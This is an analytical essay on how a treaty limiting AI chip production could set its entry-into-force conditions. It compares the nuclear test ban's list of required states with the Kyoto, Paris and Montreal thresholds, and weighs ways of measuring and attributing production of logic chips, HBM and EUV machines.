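Russia ratified in June 2000 and withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023, which reduced the count from 36 to 35. Once the treaty is in force, a party that wants to leave must give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Russia did not have to do this, because the treaty was not yet in force. A long wait for the last state to ratify therefore carries the risk that states that have already ratified will change their minds.

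The missing states are also waiting for one another. Pakistan said in 1996 that it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed. Egypt and Iran are unlikely to ratify before Israel does. The US Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999 has made it easier for China to delay. Chip producers could get into a similar position if, say, China and the United States each made its ratification depend on the other's.

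### Why nobody can shorten the list

States cannot solve this by removing names from Annex 2, because Article VII lets them propose amendments only after the treaty has entered into force. India, for example, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, so the parties could remove India from the list only after it had ratified.

Even then, a single negative vote would defeat an amendment. The treaty has a quicker procedure for technical changes to parts of the protocol on verification and to the protocol's annexes, but it doesn't apply to the list of 44, which is in an annex to the treaty itself.

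The treaty provides for conferences on how to speed up ratification, an idea some delegates in 1996 called a "handwringing conference". The ratifying states have held these conferences about every two years since 1999. They make decisions there by consensus and cannot waive a missing ratification.

The ratifying states could go outside the treaty's own rules and agree to apply its terms provisionally among themselves. Johnson argues that international law permits this but treats it as a last resort for when only one or two states are holding out. Nine are holding out now, including the three largest nuclear powers, so that condition is not met. States could also negotiate a new treaty with a different clause, but they would have to reopen everything else they settled in 1996.

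### Was the strict list worth it?

The argument for the list is that a test ban achieves little unless the states that test nuclear weapons join it. Without them, it would bind countries such as Peru and Norway, which were never going to explode a nuclear weapon, and leave the nuclear powers free to test.

One way to judge the list is to apply the rejected formulas to the ratifications of July 2026.

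| Formula | What it required | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain number (Australia and Indonesia) | Any 60 states | Met |
| Number with a core (Sweden) | 40 states, including the five declared nuclear powers | Not met: China, Russia and the United States missing |
| Most of the reactor list (Iran) | 65 of 68 states | Not met: at least nine missing |
| The eight (Britain) | Eight states | Not met: only Britain and France have ratified |
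| Staged formula (Ramaker) | The station list or, after five years, 75 ratifications | Second condition met, subject to a conference vote if any ratifying state asked for one |
| Annex 2 (adopted) | 44 states | Not met: nine missing |

Every formula that required all five declared nuclear powers would also have failed. The length of the list made entry into force harder, but the main obstacle is that the most important states do not want to be bound. Only the plain number and the staged formula would have brought the treaty into force, and neither would have bound the United States, China or India.

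Those two formulas would probably have worked less well than the table suggests. Governments ratified knowing that the treaty would not bind them until the nuclear powers had joined. France and Britain, which both ratified in 1998, might have waited if their ratifications had helped bring the treaty into force without the other nuclear powers.

Supporters of a low bar reply that important states often join later, once a treaty is working. The NPT needed only three named states and 40 others to enter into force, which it did in 1970, and China and France joined in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention named no states, and the Clinton administration persuaded the Senate to approve it in April 1997 partly by arguing that the United States would miss out on important posts if the convention started without it. These are good precedents, but the NPT's low bar has not brought in India, Israel or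 Pakistan either.

Defenders of the list can also argue that without it there would have been no treaty, because China, Russia and Britain would have walked away. But Johnson concludes that none of the three would have rejected a slightly looser clause. The evidence includes a former American official's memory of a Russian memo, which proposed that the five declared powers conclude the treaty among themselves if the Conference failed to finish by September. That is weak support for such a firm conclusion, but it suggests that Russia could have accepted a treaty without India, Israel and Pakistan.

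Of the five states that insisted on all eight, only Britain has a ratification in place today. China and Egypt have not ratified, Pakistan has not signed, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Their demand guaranteed that the treaty would not bind them before it bound their rivals, and it did not commit them to join. Drafters of a chip agreement should be wary of a government that asks for a long list of required parties but will not say when it expects to ratify.

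### What works without entry into force

The treaty has still achieved a good deal. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty did not cause all of this decline, since several nuclear powers had already stopped testing before it opened for signature. But it gave governments a common standard, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since.

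The monitoring system also works. The signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and it has built and certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities. When North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion, and signatories had a preliminary analysis within two hours. Two weeks later, a station in Canada, about 7,000 kilometres away, picked up radioactive xenon that confirmed the explosion was nuclear. The system was far from complete at the time, and it was designed to detect larger explosions.

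Inspections are the main thing missing. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes American accusations that China and Russia have carried out very small tests, the hardest kind to detect from a distance. If the treaty were in force, its members could vote to send inspectors to the site. Because it is not, the accusations remain unresolved, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding difficulties also threaten the monitoring work.

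A chip agreement would be harder to monitor than a nuclear test ban while it waited for its last required state to ratify. Seismic stations can detect an explosion from another continent without the responsible state's cooperation. Counting the AI chips that leave a fab would probably require inspectors or instruments inside the building, and a government that had not ratified could refuse to allow them.

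## Does a production share avoid giving one state a veto?

The test ban treaty gave each of 44 states a veto by naming them. An aggregate threshold, which counts only the ratifying states' combined share, names no states, but it still gives a producer a veto if the others cannot reach the threshold without it. Greenhouse gas emissions are spread widely enough to avoid this, at least until a big emitter refuses to join, but most steps in advanced chip production are too concentrated.

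Commodity agreements, such as the 1962 one on coffee, used exporters' shares in this way. The three environmental treaties below are a more useful comparison because they set limits that some large producers did not want.

### How large a share amounts to a veto

Suppose that all producers' shares add up to 100 percent, and that the treaty needs ratification by states holding at least T percent. If a state with s percent stays out, the others can reach at most 100 − s. They fall short when:

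> 100 − s < T, which is the same as s > 100 − T

A blocking share is therefore any share above 100 − T. A state needs more than 45 percent to block the treaty alone if the threshold is 55 percent, and more than 40 percent if it is 60 percent. In the earlier example of four states with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the largest had no veto at a threshold of 60 percent because the other three together held exactly 60 percent. It would have had a veto if the clause had said "more than 60 percent" instead of "at least 60 percent".

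The same rule applies to the combined share of states that refuse together. Two states with 25 percent each can block a treaty that needs 55 percent, although neither can do so alone.

Each refusal therefore lowers the share another state needs to block the treaty. Once states holding r percent of production have refused, any other state with a share above 100 − T − r can block it. A state with no veto when the treaty opens for signature may have one a few years later, even if it produces no more than before.

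A higher threshold gives more states a veto. At 85 percent, any state with more than 15 percent of production can block the agreement, and a 15 percent per-state trigger would require the same states. The two rules still differ for small producers, because four states with 4 percent each could together block the agreement under the 85 percent threshold but not under the per-state trigger.

### Kyoto: a veto that appeared later

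The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised states. Under Article 25, it could enter into force only after at least 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised states that together accounted for at least 55 percent of the carbon dioxide emitted by all industrialised states in 1990.

The UNFCCC, the protocol's parent UN climate convention, published the 1990 figures in an official table. The United States had 36.1 percent, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5 and Germany 7.4. No state had more than 45 percent, so none had a veto.

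The chair of the negotiations, Raúl Estrada of Argentina, considered the risk of a single-state veto when he chose the threshold. Japan and Canada had asked for 75 percent, while China and the G-77 group of developing countries wanted no more than 50. Estrada added a footnote to the draft warning ministers that 75 percent would let one party block the protocol. Only the United States was large enough to do so, though the footnote did not name it. Estrada then proposed 60 and finally 55. In the closing session Canada still wanted 65 and Japan 60, and Estrada ruled that there was no consensus to change the figure.

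In 2001 the United States announced that it would not ratify the protocol. That took up 36.1 of the 45 percentage points the protocol could do without, leaving 8.9. Russia, with 17.4 percent, could now block the protocol alone. Japan's share was slightly too small to do the same. The fifteen states then in the European Union, with 24 percent, could have blocked it as a group.

Australia, with 2.1 percent, also stayed out until December 2007, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol*. That left a margin of 6.8 points, small enough that Japan or Germany could also have blocked the protocol. Both wanted it and ratified it, so its entry into force depended on Russia. Without the United States, Australia and Russia, the industrialised states in the table held only 44.4 percent. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven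 years after its adoption.

The condition on the number of states was much easier to meet. Iceland was the 55th state to ratify, according to Cliffipedia's *List of parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, and its emissions round to 0.0 percent in the official table.

The same table shows what would have happened under the other thresholds that governments proposed.

| Threshold | Who wanted it | Could block alone at the start | Could block alone with the United States and Australia out |
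|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | G-77 and China, as a maximum | Nobody | Russia |
| 55% | Adopted | Nobody | Russia, Japan, Germany |
| 60% | Japan, in the closing session | Nobody | Nine states, from Russia down to Spain |
| 65% | Canada, in the closing session | United States | Threshold out of reach |
| 75% | Japan and Canada, earlier | United States | Threshold out of reach |

With a 65 percent threshold, the American refusal would have ended the protocol. But a 50 percent threshold would still have left Russia with a veto. With the United States and Australia out, removing that veto would have required a threshold of about 44 percent or less, and the protocol could then have started without covering most of the emissions it was supposed to limit.

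Kyoto did take effect, but without the largest emitter in the table. The encyclopedia entry lists this among critics' main complaints, along with the lack of binding limits for China and India. Neither of those countries could affect the 55 percent condition, which counted only industrialised states. The table also left out Ukraine, a large emitter that had not submitted its first national report in time. If the drafters leave a state out of the count, it can neither help meet the threshold nor block it, however much it produces.

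### Paris: no veto, and no hold on its members

The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the thresholds of 55 parties and 55 percent of emissions but counted the emissions of the whole world. In the UNFCCC table for Paris, China has 20.09 percent, the United States 17.89, the European Union 12.08 and Russia 7.53. Blocking the agreement would have taken more than 45 percent, and no state comes near that. China and the United States together have only 37.98, so the smallest group that could have blocked it is those two plus Russia, at 45.5 percent.

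Paris entered into force much faster than Kyoto. Governments adopted it on 12 December 2015 and met both conditions on 5 October 2016, according to the United Nations' depositary notice, *Entry into Force* (2016). It took effect on 4 November, less than eleven months after adoption.

The flatter shares were only part of the reason. Joining Paris was easier for governments than joining Kyoto, because Paris lets each country set its own target. China and the United States also joined early. If both had refused, the margin would have fallen to 7 points, and Russia could have blocked the agreement, as it could with Kyoto.

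The threshold also did nothing to keep large emitters in the agreement. As *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts, the United States withdrew once the three-year waiting period ended, rejoined soon after, and gave notice of withdrawal again four years later. The agreement stayed in force because the 55 percent condition applies only to its start. Parties that stay in do not always comply either. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted the climate plans due that February.

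A producer's exit from a chip agreement could do as much damage as its refusal to join. Drafters who think a certain share of production is essential would need a separate clause for what happens if the members' share later falls below that level. The clause could, for example, let the remaining members suspend their own limits.

### Montreal: an argument over 10 percent

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is closer to the chip case because a few countries made most of those chemicals. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in aerosol cans and many manufacturing processes.

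About a week before the signing, the United States proposed giving a veto to any country with at least 10 percent of world CFC production. Under the draft then, only countries with a combined 40 percent could block the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*, American officials wanted to protect their companies from competitors in countries that did not join. One official also expected all the major countries to join, which would make the veto more symbolic than real.

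The Soviet Union supported the idea, while Canada, France, Australia, New Zealand and several Scandinavian countries opposed it. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, complained that it would give America's trade rivals a veto over environmental policy. Tom Clarkson, who led New Zealand's delegation, compared it to "basing votes at the International Whaling Commission on the size of your catch". The same objection applies to any production criterion, including one for chips, because it gives the most power to block limits to the states with the most to lose from them.

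By the rule above, an aggregate threshold of 90 percent would roughly give a veto to every state with 10 percent, and the draft's 40 percent corresponds to a threshold of 60 percent. The negotiators settled much nearer to the draft. UNEP's *Article 16* required at least eleven ratifications, from states or regional organisations representing at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, so blocking the protocol took more than a third of that consumption. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed.

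The final text counted consumption, which the protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 20 percent of the world's CFCs and exported half of them would count for only 10 percent. Counting consumption of AI chips would greatly reduce the weight of Taiwan, which sells most of its output abroad, and increase the weight of the countries that buy its chips.

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging of the three cases, since it took effect on time and with a fairly high threshold. But American officials could not have known in 1987 that the other producers would join. Britain took a similar risk in the test ban talks, and that treaty still has not entered into force.

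### What the rule gives for chips

The next table applies three thresholds to the chip shares given earlier. The last row is an invented case where production has spread to five states, A to E.

| What the threshold counts | Required at 55% | Required at 75% | Required at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines (Netherlands 100%) | Netherlands | Netherlands | Netherlands |
| HBM revenue (South Korea 83%, United States 18%) | South Korea | South Korea | South Korea, United States |
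| Most advanced logic (Taiwan about 90%) | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| All logic below 20 nm (Taiwan 45%, United States 24%, China 11%) | Taiwan, or nobody | Taiwan | Taiwan, United States |
| Invented: A 31%, B 27%, C 20%, D 13%, E 9% | Nobody | A, B | A, B, C |

The threshold hardly matters in the first three rows, because the Netherlands has a veto at any threshold above zero, Taiwan at any above about 10 percent, and South Korea at any above about 18 percent. An agreement that set a threshold of 85 percent for each of EUV machines, HBM and the most advanced logic would need the Netherlands, South Korea, the United States and Taiwan. Naming the four states that are hardest to replace would create the same vetoes.

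In the invented distribution, a list naming all five producers would give each of them a veto. A 55 percent threshold would give no single producer a veto, though any two of the three largest could still block the agreement together. If A refused to join, B and C would each gain a veto, as Russia did under Kyoto.

The broad count of logic chips lies between these extremes. By the OECD's figures, Taiwan has about 44.9 percent of capacity, and a threshold of 55 percent gives a veto to any state with more than 45 percent. Taiwan falls short by a few thousand wafers a month, which is well within the rounding of the data, so a recount could give it a veto. A drafter can lower this risk by choosing a threshold that keeps the blocking share well away from any large producer's actual share.

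### One index or three thresholds

Drafters might prefer a single index to three thresholds, since they would have only one number to negotiate. The simplest version averages each state's shares of EUV machines, HBM and the most advanced logic. On current figures, the Netherlands would score 33, Taiwan 30, South Korea 28 and the United States at least 6.

With a threshold of 55, none of them would have a veto, but the agreement could then start without the Netherlands and its EUV machines. An index lets a large share of one step make up for a small share of another, but a fab cannot use extra memory chips in place of a lithography machine.

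Raising the index threshold to 75 would make the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all required again. Three separate thresholds of 55 percent would have the same effect and make the requirement easier to see.

Governments would also find it hard to agree on the weights, because each would quickly work out which ones favoured it. If logic counted for 60 percent of the index and the other two steps for 20 percent each, Taiwan would score 54 and have a veto at a threshold of 55. The agreement could then start even if the Netherlands and South Korea both refused.

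Separate thresholds avoid this bargaining, but all of them must be met, so a state that can block one can block the agreement. Each step the drafters add may create another veto, so it makes sense to include only steps where a missing producer could defeat the agreement's purpose.

### How high should the threshold be?

Theory gives some support to both sides. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) models a proposal that any of N parties can veto. Each party gains b if the proposal passes, secures s for itself by using its veto, and thinks that each of the others will go along with probability q. The others will all go along with probability q multiplied by itself N − 1 times, so a party holds back its veto only if:

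> b × q^(N−1) ≥ s, which means that q must be at least (s/b)^(1/(N−1))

Suppose that using the veto is worth half as much as the agreement. With two parties, each will go along only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so. With four, each must think every other party is at least 79 percent likely to go along, and with 44, the number the test ban requires, at least 98 percent. The formula assumes that the parties decide independently, which is unrealistic for governments that watch one another closely, and the paper notes that communication and linked expectations can change the result. Even so, the formula helps explain why a few extra required parties can do so much harm.

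*Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* gives a reason to allow a veto. It finds that when committee members cooperate voluntarily and nobody can enforce the committee's decisions, some groups may need a veto before they will cooperate.

A veto can also make a state more likely to join. If the others can start without it, a state that wants the agreement to succeed may still prefer to stay out and benefit from their restraint. A veto removes that option, because the agreement cannot start until the state ratifies. Some governments seem to see the appeal of strict participation rules. In a survey of climate negotiators, *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to prefer large minimum membership requirements.

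With a low threshold, the agreement can take effect without a producer that is able to undermine it. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, together hold about 35 percent on the OECD's broad count of logic chips. A threshold of 55 percent on that count alone would therefore let an agreement on AI chips take effect even if neither joined. At 75 percent, they could block it together, but it could still take effect if only one of them stayed out.

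This matters more for chips than for carbon dioxide, because members' emission cuts still do some good when a country stays out, but a chip producer outside the agreement could fill the orders that members refuse.

Raising the threshold is a poor way to bring in China in particular. Its 11 percent of logic capacity would become a blocking share only if the threshold were above about 89 percent, and then almost any group of small producers could block the agreement too. Yet China could probably stay outside the agreement for longer than most states with larger shares, because its supply chain is growing. A production share measures how much a state makes now, which is only a rough guide to how much damage it could do from outside the agreement.

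Restricting trade with a producer that depends on members' equipment has fewer drawbacks than setting a very high threshold. The Montreal Protocol put pressure on non-members by banning its members from importing CFCs from them, starting a year after it took effect. The MIRI draft's ban on selling chipmaking equipment to non-members would work in a similar way, especially if it covered spare parts. Any threshold for EUV machines would guarantee that the Netherlands was a member. The agreement could then set a lower threshold for logic chips, perhaps 60 or 65 percent, since a logic producer that stayed out would find it hard to expand.

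This would work less well against a state that already had plenty of machines or could make its own. It would also take time to work, because existing fabs could keep running until they needed parts they could not replace.

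## What exactly would be counted, and whose production would it be?

A 60 percent threshold for logic chips means little until the drafters say what it is a percentage of. They could count wafers, finished chips, sales or computing power, and a state's share can differ severalfold from one measure to another. They must also decide whether to credit the output of a Taiwanese company's fab in Arizona to Taiwan or the United States.

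American export controls are the best available guide to defining which chips count, because companies need to know exactly which chips require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes these controls, defined advanced chips in 2022 and has revised the definition since. The analogy is limited because a company avoiding export controls gains by making its chips look less advanced, while a state under an entry-into-force clause might want its share of production to look either small, to escape pressure to ratify, or large, to gain a veto.

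### Wafers, chips or computing power

Suppose two states have fabs of the same size. State P is an established producer, and State Q is a newcomer without EUV machines. P starts 45,000 wafers a month, gets 50 working processors from each and charges $20,000 a wafer. Q starts 30,000 wafers a month, gets 20 working processors from each and charges $10,000 a wafer. Q's processors are half as fast as P's. All these numbers are invented.

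| Monthly measure | State P | State Q | Q's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 50,000 wafers | 50,000 wafers | 50% |
| Wafers started | 45,000 | 30,000 | 40% |
| Revenue | $900 million | $300 million | 25% |
| Working chips shipped | 2.25 million | 0.6 million | 21% |
| Computing power (one P chip = 1) | 2.25 million | 0.3 million | 12% |

Q has half the world's production by the first measure and about an eighth by the last. China's position is something like Q's, so counting capacity overstates its share.

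Installed capacity changes slowly, and outsiders can estimate it from a fab's buildings and machines. But it includes idle lines, and the count has to be adjusted for wafer size. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so the OECD converts capacity to 8-inch equivalents. Wafer starts measure how many wafers a fab actually begins processing. A company can cut them for a few months in a slump or for show, so a treaty should count them over a full year.

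Working chips are harder to count, because companies guard their yields closely and can divide one large processor into several smaller pieces of silicon, called dies. Revenue depends on prices and exchange rates, and it is a poor measure for Intel, which has to set an internal price for the chips it makes for itself.

Computing power is closest to what an AI agreement is meant to control. BIS already has a unit for it, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A rule from November 2026 uses this unit to set a limit for data centres that serve companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The limit is 12 million units, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's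 H100 processors.

If production is measured in computing power, though, the fab gets credit for the designer's work. If Nvidia doubled the speed of its processors, Taiwan's share would rise without TSMC making another wafer.

Computing power is also hard to check. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that customers may misstate a chip's performance to the foundry that makes it. The foundry may have no right to analyse the design file, and could struggle to work out the performance from it even if it did. BIS concluded that controls would work better if based on the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors, which it can confirm with the company that packages the chip.

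### Why "3 nanometres" is not a measurement

Any count of advanced wafers needs a rule for which wafers are advanced. One simple rule would use the number in the name of the process, which until the 1990s roughly matched a real dimension, such as the length of the gate that switches a transistor on and off. It no longer does, because chipmakers kept lowering the number with each generation even when much of the improvement came from changing the transistor's shape. On a 3-nanometre chip, the closest wires are more than 20 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre.

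Chipmakers name their own processes. In 2021 Intel renamed its improved 10-nanometre process "Intel 7". It had a fair case, because the process packed transistors about as densely as its rivals' 7-nanometre processes. But if a treaty had counted wafers "at 7 nanometres or below", the new name would have immediately raised the American share.

Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, as it stood in August 2026, a logic chip is advanced if it has non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat. A laboratory can check for these with a microscope. A chip also qualifies if its process is at 16/14 nanometres or below. The definition refers to a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap for the meaning of that figure, so companies cannot change it through marketing.

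A separate US rule on chip subsidies, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), uses a real length, treating a logic chip as an older type if it has flat transistors with gates at least 28 nanometres long. That works for flat transistors but would not help to rank chips with newer transistor shapes.

Both American tests are too broad to identify the fabs that make AI processors. Chipmakers have used non-planar transistors at the leading edge since the early 2010s, so BIS's definition covers more than a decade of processes. The MIRI draft sets its threshold at 28 nanometres, which includes even older processes. A count as broad as either would understate Taiwan's share of AI processor production, as the OECD's does.

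Transistor density would make a better test. TSMC's 5-nanometre process fits more than 130 million transistors into a square millimetre and its 7-nanometre process fewer than 100 million, so a threshold of about 120 million would separate them. But the density figure depends on which circuits the company chooses to measure, so the treaty would have to specify a standard mix, as Intel proposed for the industry in 2017.

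### Lithography machines built or installed

Counting the EUV machines a state builds in a year gives almost the opposite result from counting those installed in its fabs. The Netherlands builds every commercial EUV machine but has no leading-edge fab. Most of the installed machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, with others in the United States, Japan and Ireland. A state that builds the machines can stop fabs in other countries from expanding, and the states where they are installed can halt current chip production.

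The choice between counting EUV machines alone and counting both EUV and immersion machines matters most for China. China has neither built nor installed any commercial EUV machines, and the immersion machines it plans to build in 2026 come to a little under 4 percent of combined Chinese and Dutch output. But Chinese fabs have bought many immersion machines from ASML, so China would probably pass a 10 percent trigger based on installed immersion machines.

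China might soon pass a 10 percent threshold for newly built immersion machines too. If its manufacturer makes 20 in 2027, as planned, and ASML's output rises by 30 percent to about 169, China's share will be 10.6 percent before counting Japan's machines. China would then formally be a required party, although its machines are far behind ASML's. Adding EUV machines to the count would bring China back under 10 percent, since ASML makes dozens of them a year. But that would count an EUV machine and an immersion machine equally, though an EUV machine costs more than twice as much and does a job that an immersion machine can only approximate.

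Owners can also upgrade a machine after they buy it. In January 2025 BIS added controls on equipment and software that let existing deep ultraviolet machines print finer features or align one layer more accurately with the next. A treaty that classified machines by their factory specifications would miss these upgrades.

### How much of a memory stack counts

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* describes an HBM stack as a set of DRAM dies joined by tiny vertical wires called through-silicon vias, with a base die at the bottom. The base die is a logic chip that connects the memory to the processor.

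Stacks are easy to count, but their capacity varies. In the HBM3E generation, a stack of eight memory dies holds 24 gigabytes and a stack of twelve holds 36. Counting bits accounts for this difference. Measuring revenue gives more weight to newer and faster memory, but the result also changes with prices. South Korea's share is currently about four-fifths either way, so the choice hardly matters for it.

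The choice of component matters more. SK hynix gets the base dies for its newest generation, HBM4, from TSMC, so counting base dies would credit Taiwan with a good part of South Korea's output. Counting finished stacks would credit the United States with memory from a plant that SK hynix plans to open in Indiana, even though the DRAM would still come from South Korea. Memory dies are the best component to count because they hold the data and few companies can make them well enough.

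A count of dies should include only those in working stacks. If CXMT's yield were 25 percent and SK hynix's were 70 percent, CXMT would get a little over a third as many working stacks from the same number of dies.

For export controls, BIS (2024) defined HBM by how much data it moves per second for its area. A licence is needed above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and every stack then in production exceeded that. BIS chose this measure over speed alone because a limit on speed would have let a chip designer replace one controlled stack with several slower ones at little extra cost. The control was still in the regulations in November 2026.

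This limit helps decide what counts as HBM, but not how much of it a state makes. A stack that moves 1,100 gigabytes a second and covers 110 square millimetres scores 10, five times the limit, so old and new generations fall into the same category. The measurement uses the area of the outer package if there is one, so a maker could lower the score with a bigger package, although this stack would need one of at least 550 square millimetres to get down to the limit.

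A more serious gap for a treaty is that BIS stops treating the memory as HBM once it shares a package with a processor and the package's main function is processing. BIS controls those chips separately, so little goes uncontrolled. But if a treaty counted only stacks sold separately, Samsung, which makes and packages both memory and processors, could package them together in its own plants and report fewer stacks.

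### How the American definitions aged

The definition of an advanced chip has three parts, covering logic, DRAM and NAND (the memory used in storage drives). BIS set the original limits in October 2022 and made "advanced-node integrated circuits" a defined term a year later.

| Type of chip | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025, still in force August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Non-planar, 16/14 nm or below | No change | No change |
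| NAND | 128 layers or more | No change | No change |
| DRAM | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less | Cell area below 0.0019 µm², or more than 0.288 gigabits per mm² | Cell area below 0.0026 µm², or more than 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |
| HBM | No separate limit | More than 2 GB per second per mm² | No change |

Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines on the chip. By 2024, BIS had found that fabs could fit in much more memory without reducing the half-pitch, either by using more compact cells or by stacking dies. The half-pitch definition also did not cover HBM, the memory AI needs most. BIS therefore switched to measuring the area of a memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre.

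The new figures lasted six weeks. BIS had taken them from the industry roadmap, and they follow from simple geometry. A standard DRAM cell covers six squares, each with sides as long as the half-pitch:

> 6 × 18 nm × 18 nm = 1,944 nm², or about 0.0019 µm²

But the cells in real 18-nanometre memory were larger than that, at about 0.0026 µm². The same formula gives them a half-pitch of nearly 21 nanometres. The December definition therefore left out some of the fabs BIS had meant to cover, and BIS rewrote it in January using actual production data. The revision also corrected a note that used gigabytes instead of gigabits, an eightfold difference.

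BIS (2023) defended the 128-layer limit for NAND as a way to separate memory that anyone could buy on the open market from memory that raised security concerns. The limit has not changed, but manufacturers now sell NAND with more than 300 layers, so the limit covers a lot of ordinary storage.

Limits on performance also didn't last long. In October 2023 BIS tightened its original limits on AI processors because chips just below them could train AI models almost as well as chips above them. Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers to fit under those limits.

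BIS could correct its DRAM figures in six weeks because one agency can issue a rule that takes effect on publication. Governments could not fix a mistake in a signed treaty nearly so fast, so its drafters should at least test their definition against real factories before governments sign.

### Whose production is it?

Drafters could assign production to the state where the factory is, the state where the company is headquartered, or any state that can legally block the exports. American law uses all three. It restricts what companies may ship to advanced fabs in China and also applies to Chinese companies abroad. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, for example, excludes exporters whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also tells data centres and foundries to look for indirect ownership of their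 customers.

Headquarters is a more practical test than share ownership. Foreign investors hold more than 70 percent of TSMC's shares, but its fabs in Taiwan are still regarded as Taiwanese.

Licensing power reaches furthest, because the United States claims the right to license many chipmaking tools built abroad if they, or even one chip inside them, were made with American technology. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* calls this the "Just One IC Rule", since a single integrated circuit can bring a whole machine under American control. BIS presumes that every chip in the world was made with American technology. But the United States largely exempts exports from allies with their own controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

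Three real cases show how far apart these rules can be.

TSMC's Arizona fab is in the United States, but the company is headquartered in Taiwan. Washington can license the fab's exports, and Taiwan can restrict the process technology it depends on. Even the place of production is not entirely clear, because TSMC has sent wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. BIS counts fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging as parts of producing a chip, so under that definition both states produced those chips. A treaty should say that a chip is produced where its wafer is fabricated.

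Micron makes its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Japan and Taiwan and is adding a packaging plant in Singapore. The United States has 18 percent of world HBM revenue if an agreement counts by where companies are headquartered, but currently has close to none if it counts by where the memory is made. Under the second method, neither Japan nor Taiwan would reach 10 percent if they split Micron's output evenly.

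ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands, with mirrors and a laser from Germany and a light source developed in San Diego. If production is assigned by place of assembly or by company headquarters, the machines count as Dutch. If it is assigned by licensing power, they also count as German and American, because either country could withhold a part that nobody else makes.

The next table applies a 10 percent trigger to each state. The logic column uses Counterpoint Research's forecast of 2027 capacity at 10 nanometres and below, and the HBM column uses second-quarter 2026 revenue. There are no percentages for licensing power, so the last row lists states that could block an essential input or the product itself.

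| Rule | Logic | HBM | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the factory | Taiwan, United States, South Korea | South Korea, and perhaps Taiwan or Japan | Netherlands |
| Company headquarters | Taiwan, South Korea, probably United States | South Korea, United States | Netherlands |
| Licensing power | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, Netherlands, Germany, Japan | The same six | Netherlands, Germany, United States |

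If production is assigned by company headquarters, the American entry for logic depends on Intel. TrendForce expected the United States to have 17 percent of advanced foundry capacity in 2027, but TSMC and Samsung will own more than half of that. American companies would be left with less than 8.5 percent, plus any capacity they have abroad. If the treaty counted only foundries and assigned their production by headquarters, the United States might not be a required party for logic.

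China does not appear in the table. It would pass the trigger for logic chips counted by where they are made if the OECD's broader count were used, since its share there is 11 percent.

A rule based on licensing power would come closest to listing the states that could stop production, but an aggregate threshold would make no sense. Several states can block the same machine, so their shares would add up to far more than 100 percent. The treaty would also have to accept or reject Washington's claim over foreign-made tools, and China would be unlikely to sign a text that accepted it. Drafters who want to include these states would do better to name them.

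### Which measure tracks the power to stop production?

A government's power over a factory depends mostly on where the factory is. In 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the headquarters of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short. Nexperia makes simple chips, not AI processors, but Dutch control of the headquarters did not keep exports from the Chinese plant going.

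Of the measures discussed here, the number of EUV machines built in a year is the best guide to who could stop the growth of AI chip production. One company makes these machines, and they are few and very large, so the count is easy to make and hard to fake. But cutting off new machines would not stop chip production quickly, because existing fabs could run for years on the machines they have. To identify who could stop production at once, drafters should count leading-edge wafers started over a full year, by the location of the fab, and HBM bits in working stacks, by where the memory dies were made. Computing power would be a better measure than wafers if there were a reliable way to check it.

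States and companies could try to distort any of these counts. Relabelling is the easiest method, and it mostly defeats definitions based on process names. A density test, or a rule counting every wafer exposed on an EUV machine, would be harder to get round. But the EUV rule would leave out China's advanced chips, which SMIC makes on immersion machines, so drafters would need to add a density test to cover them.

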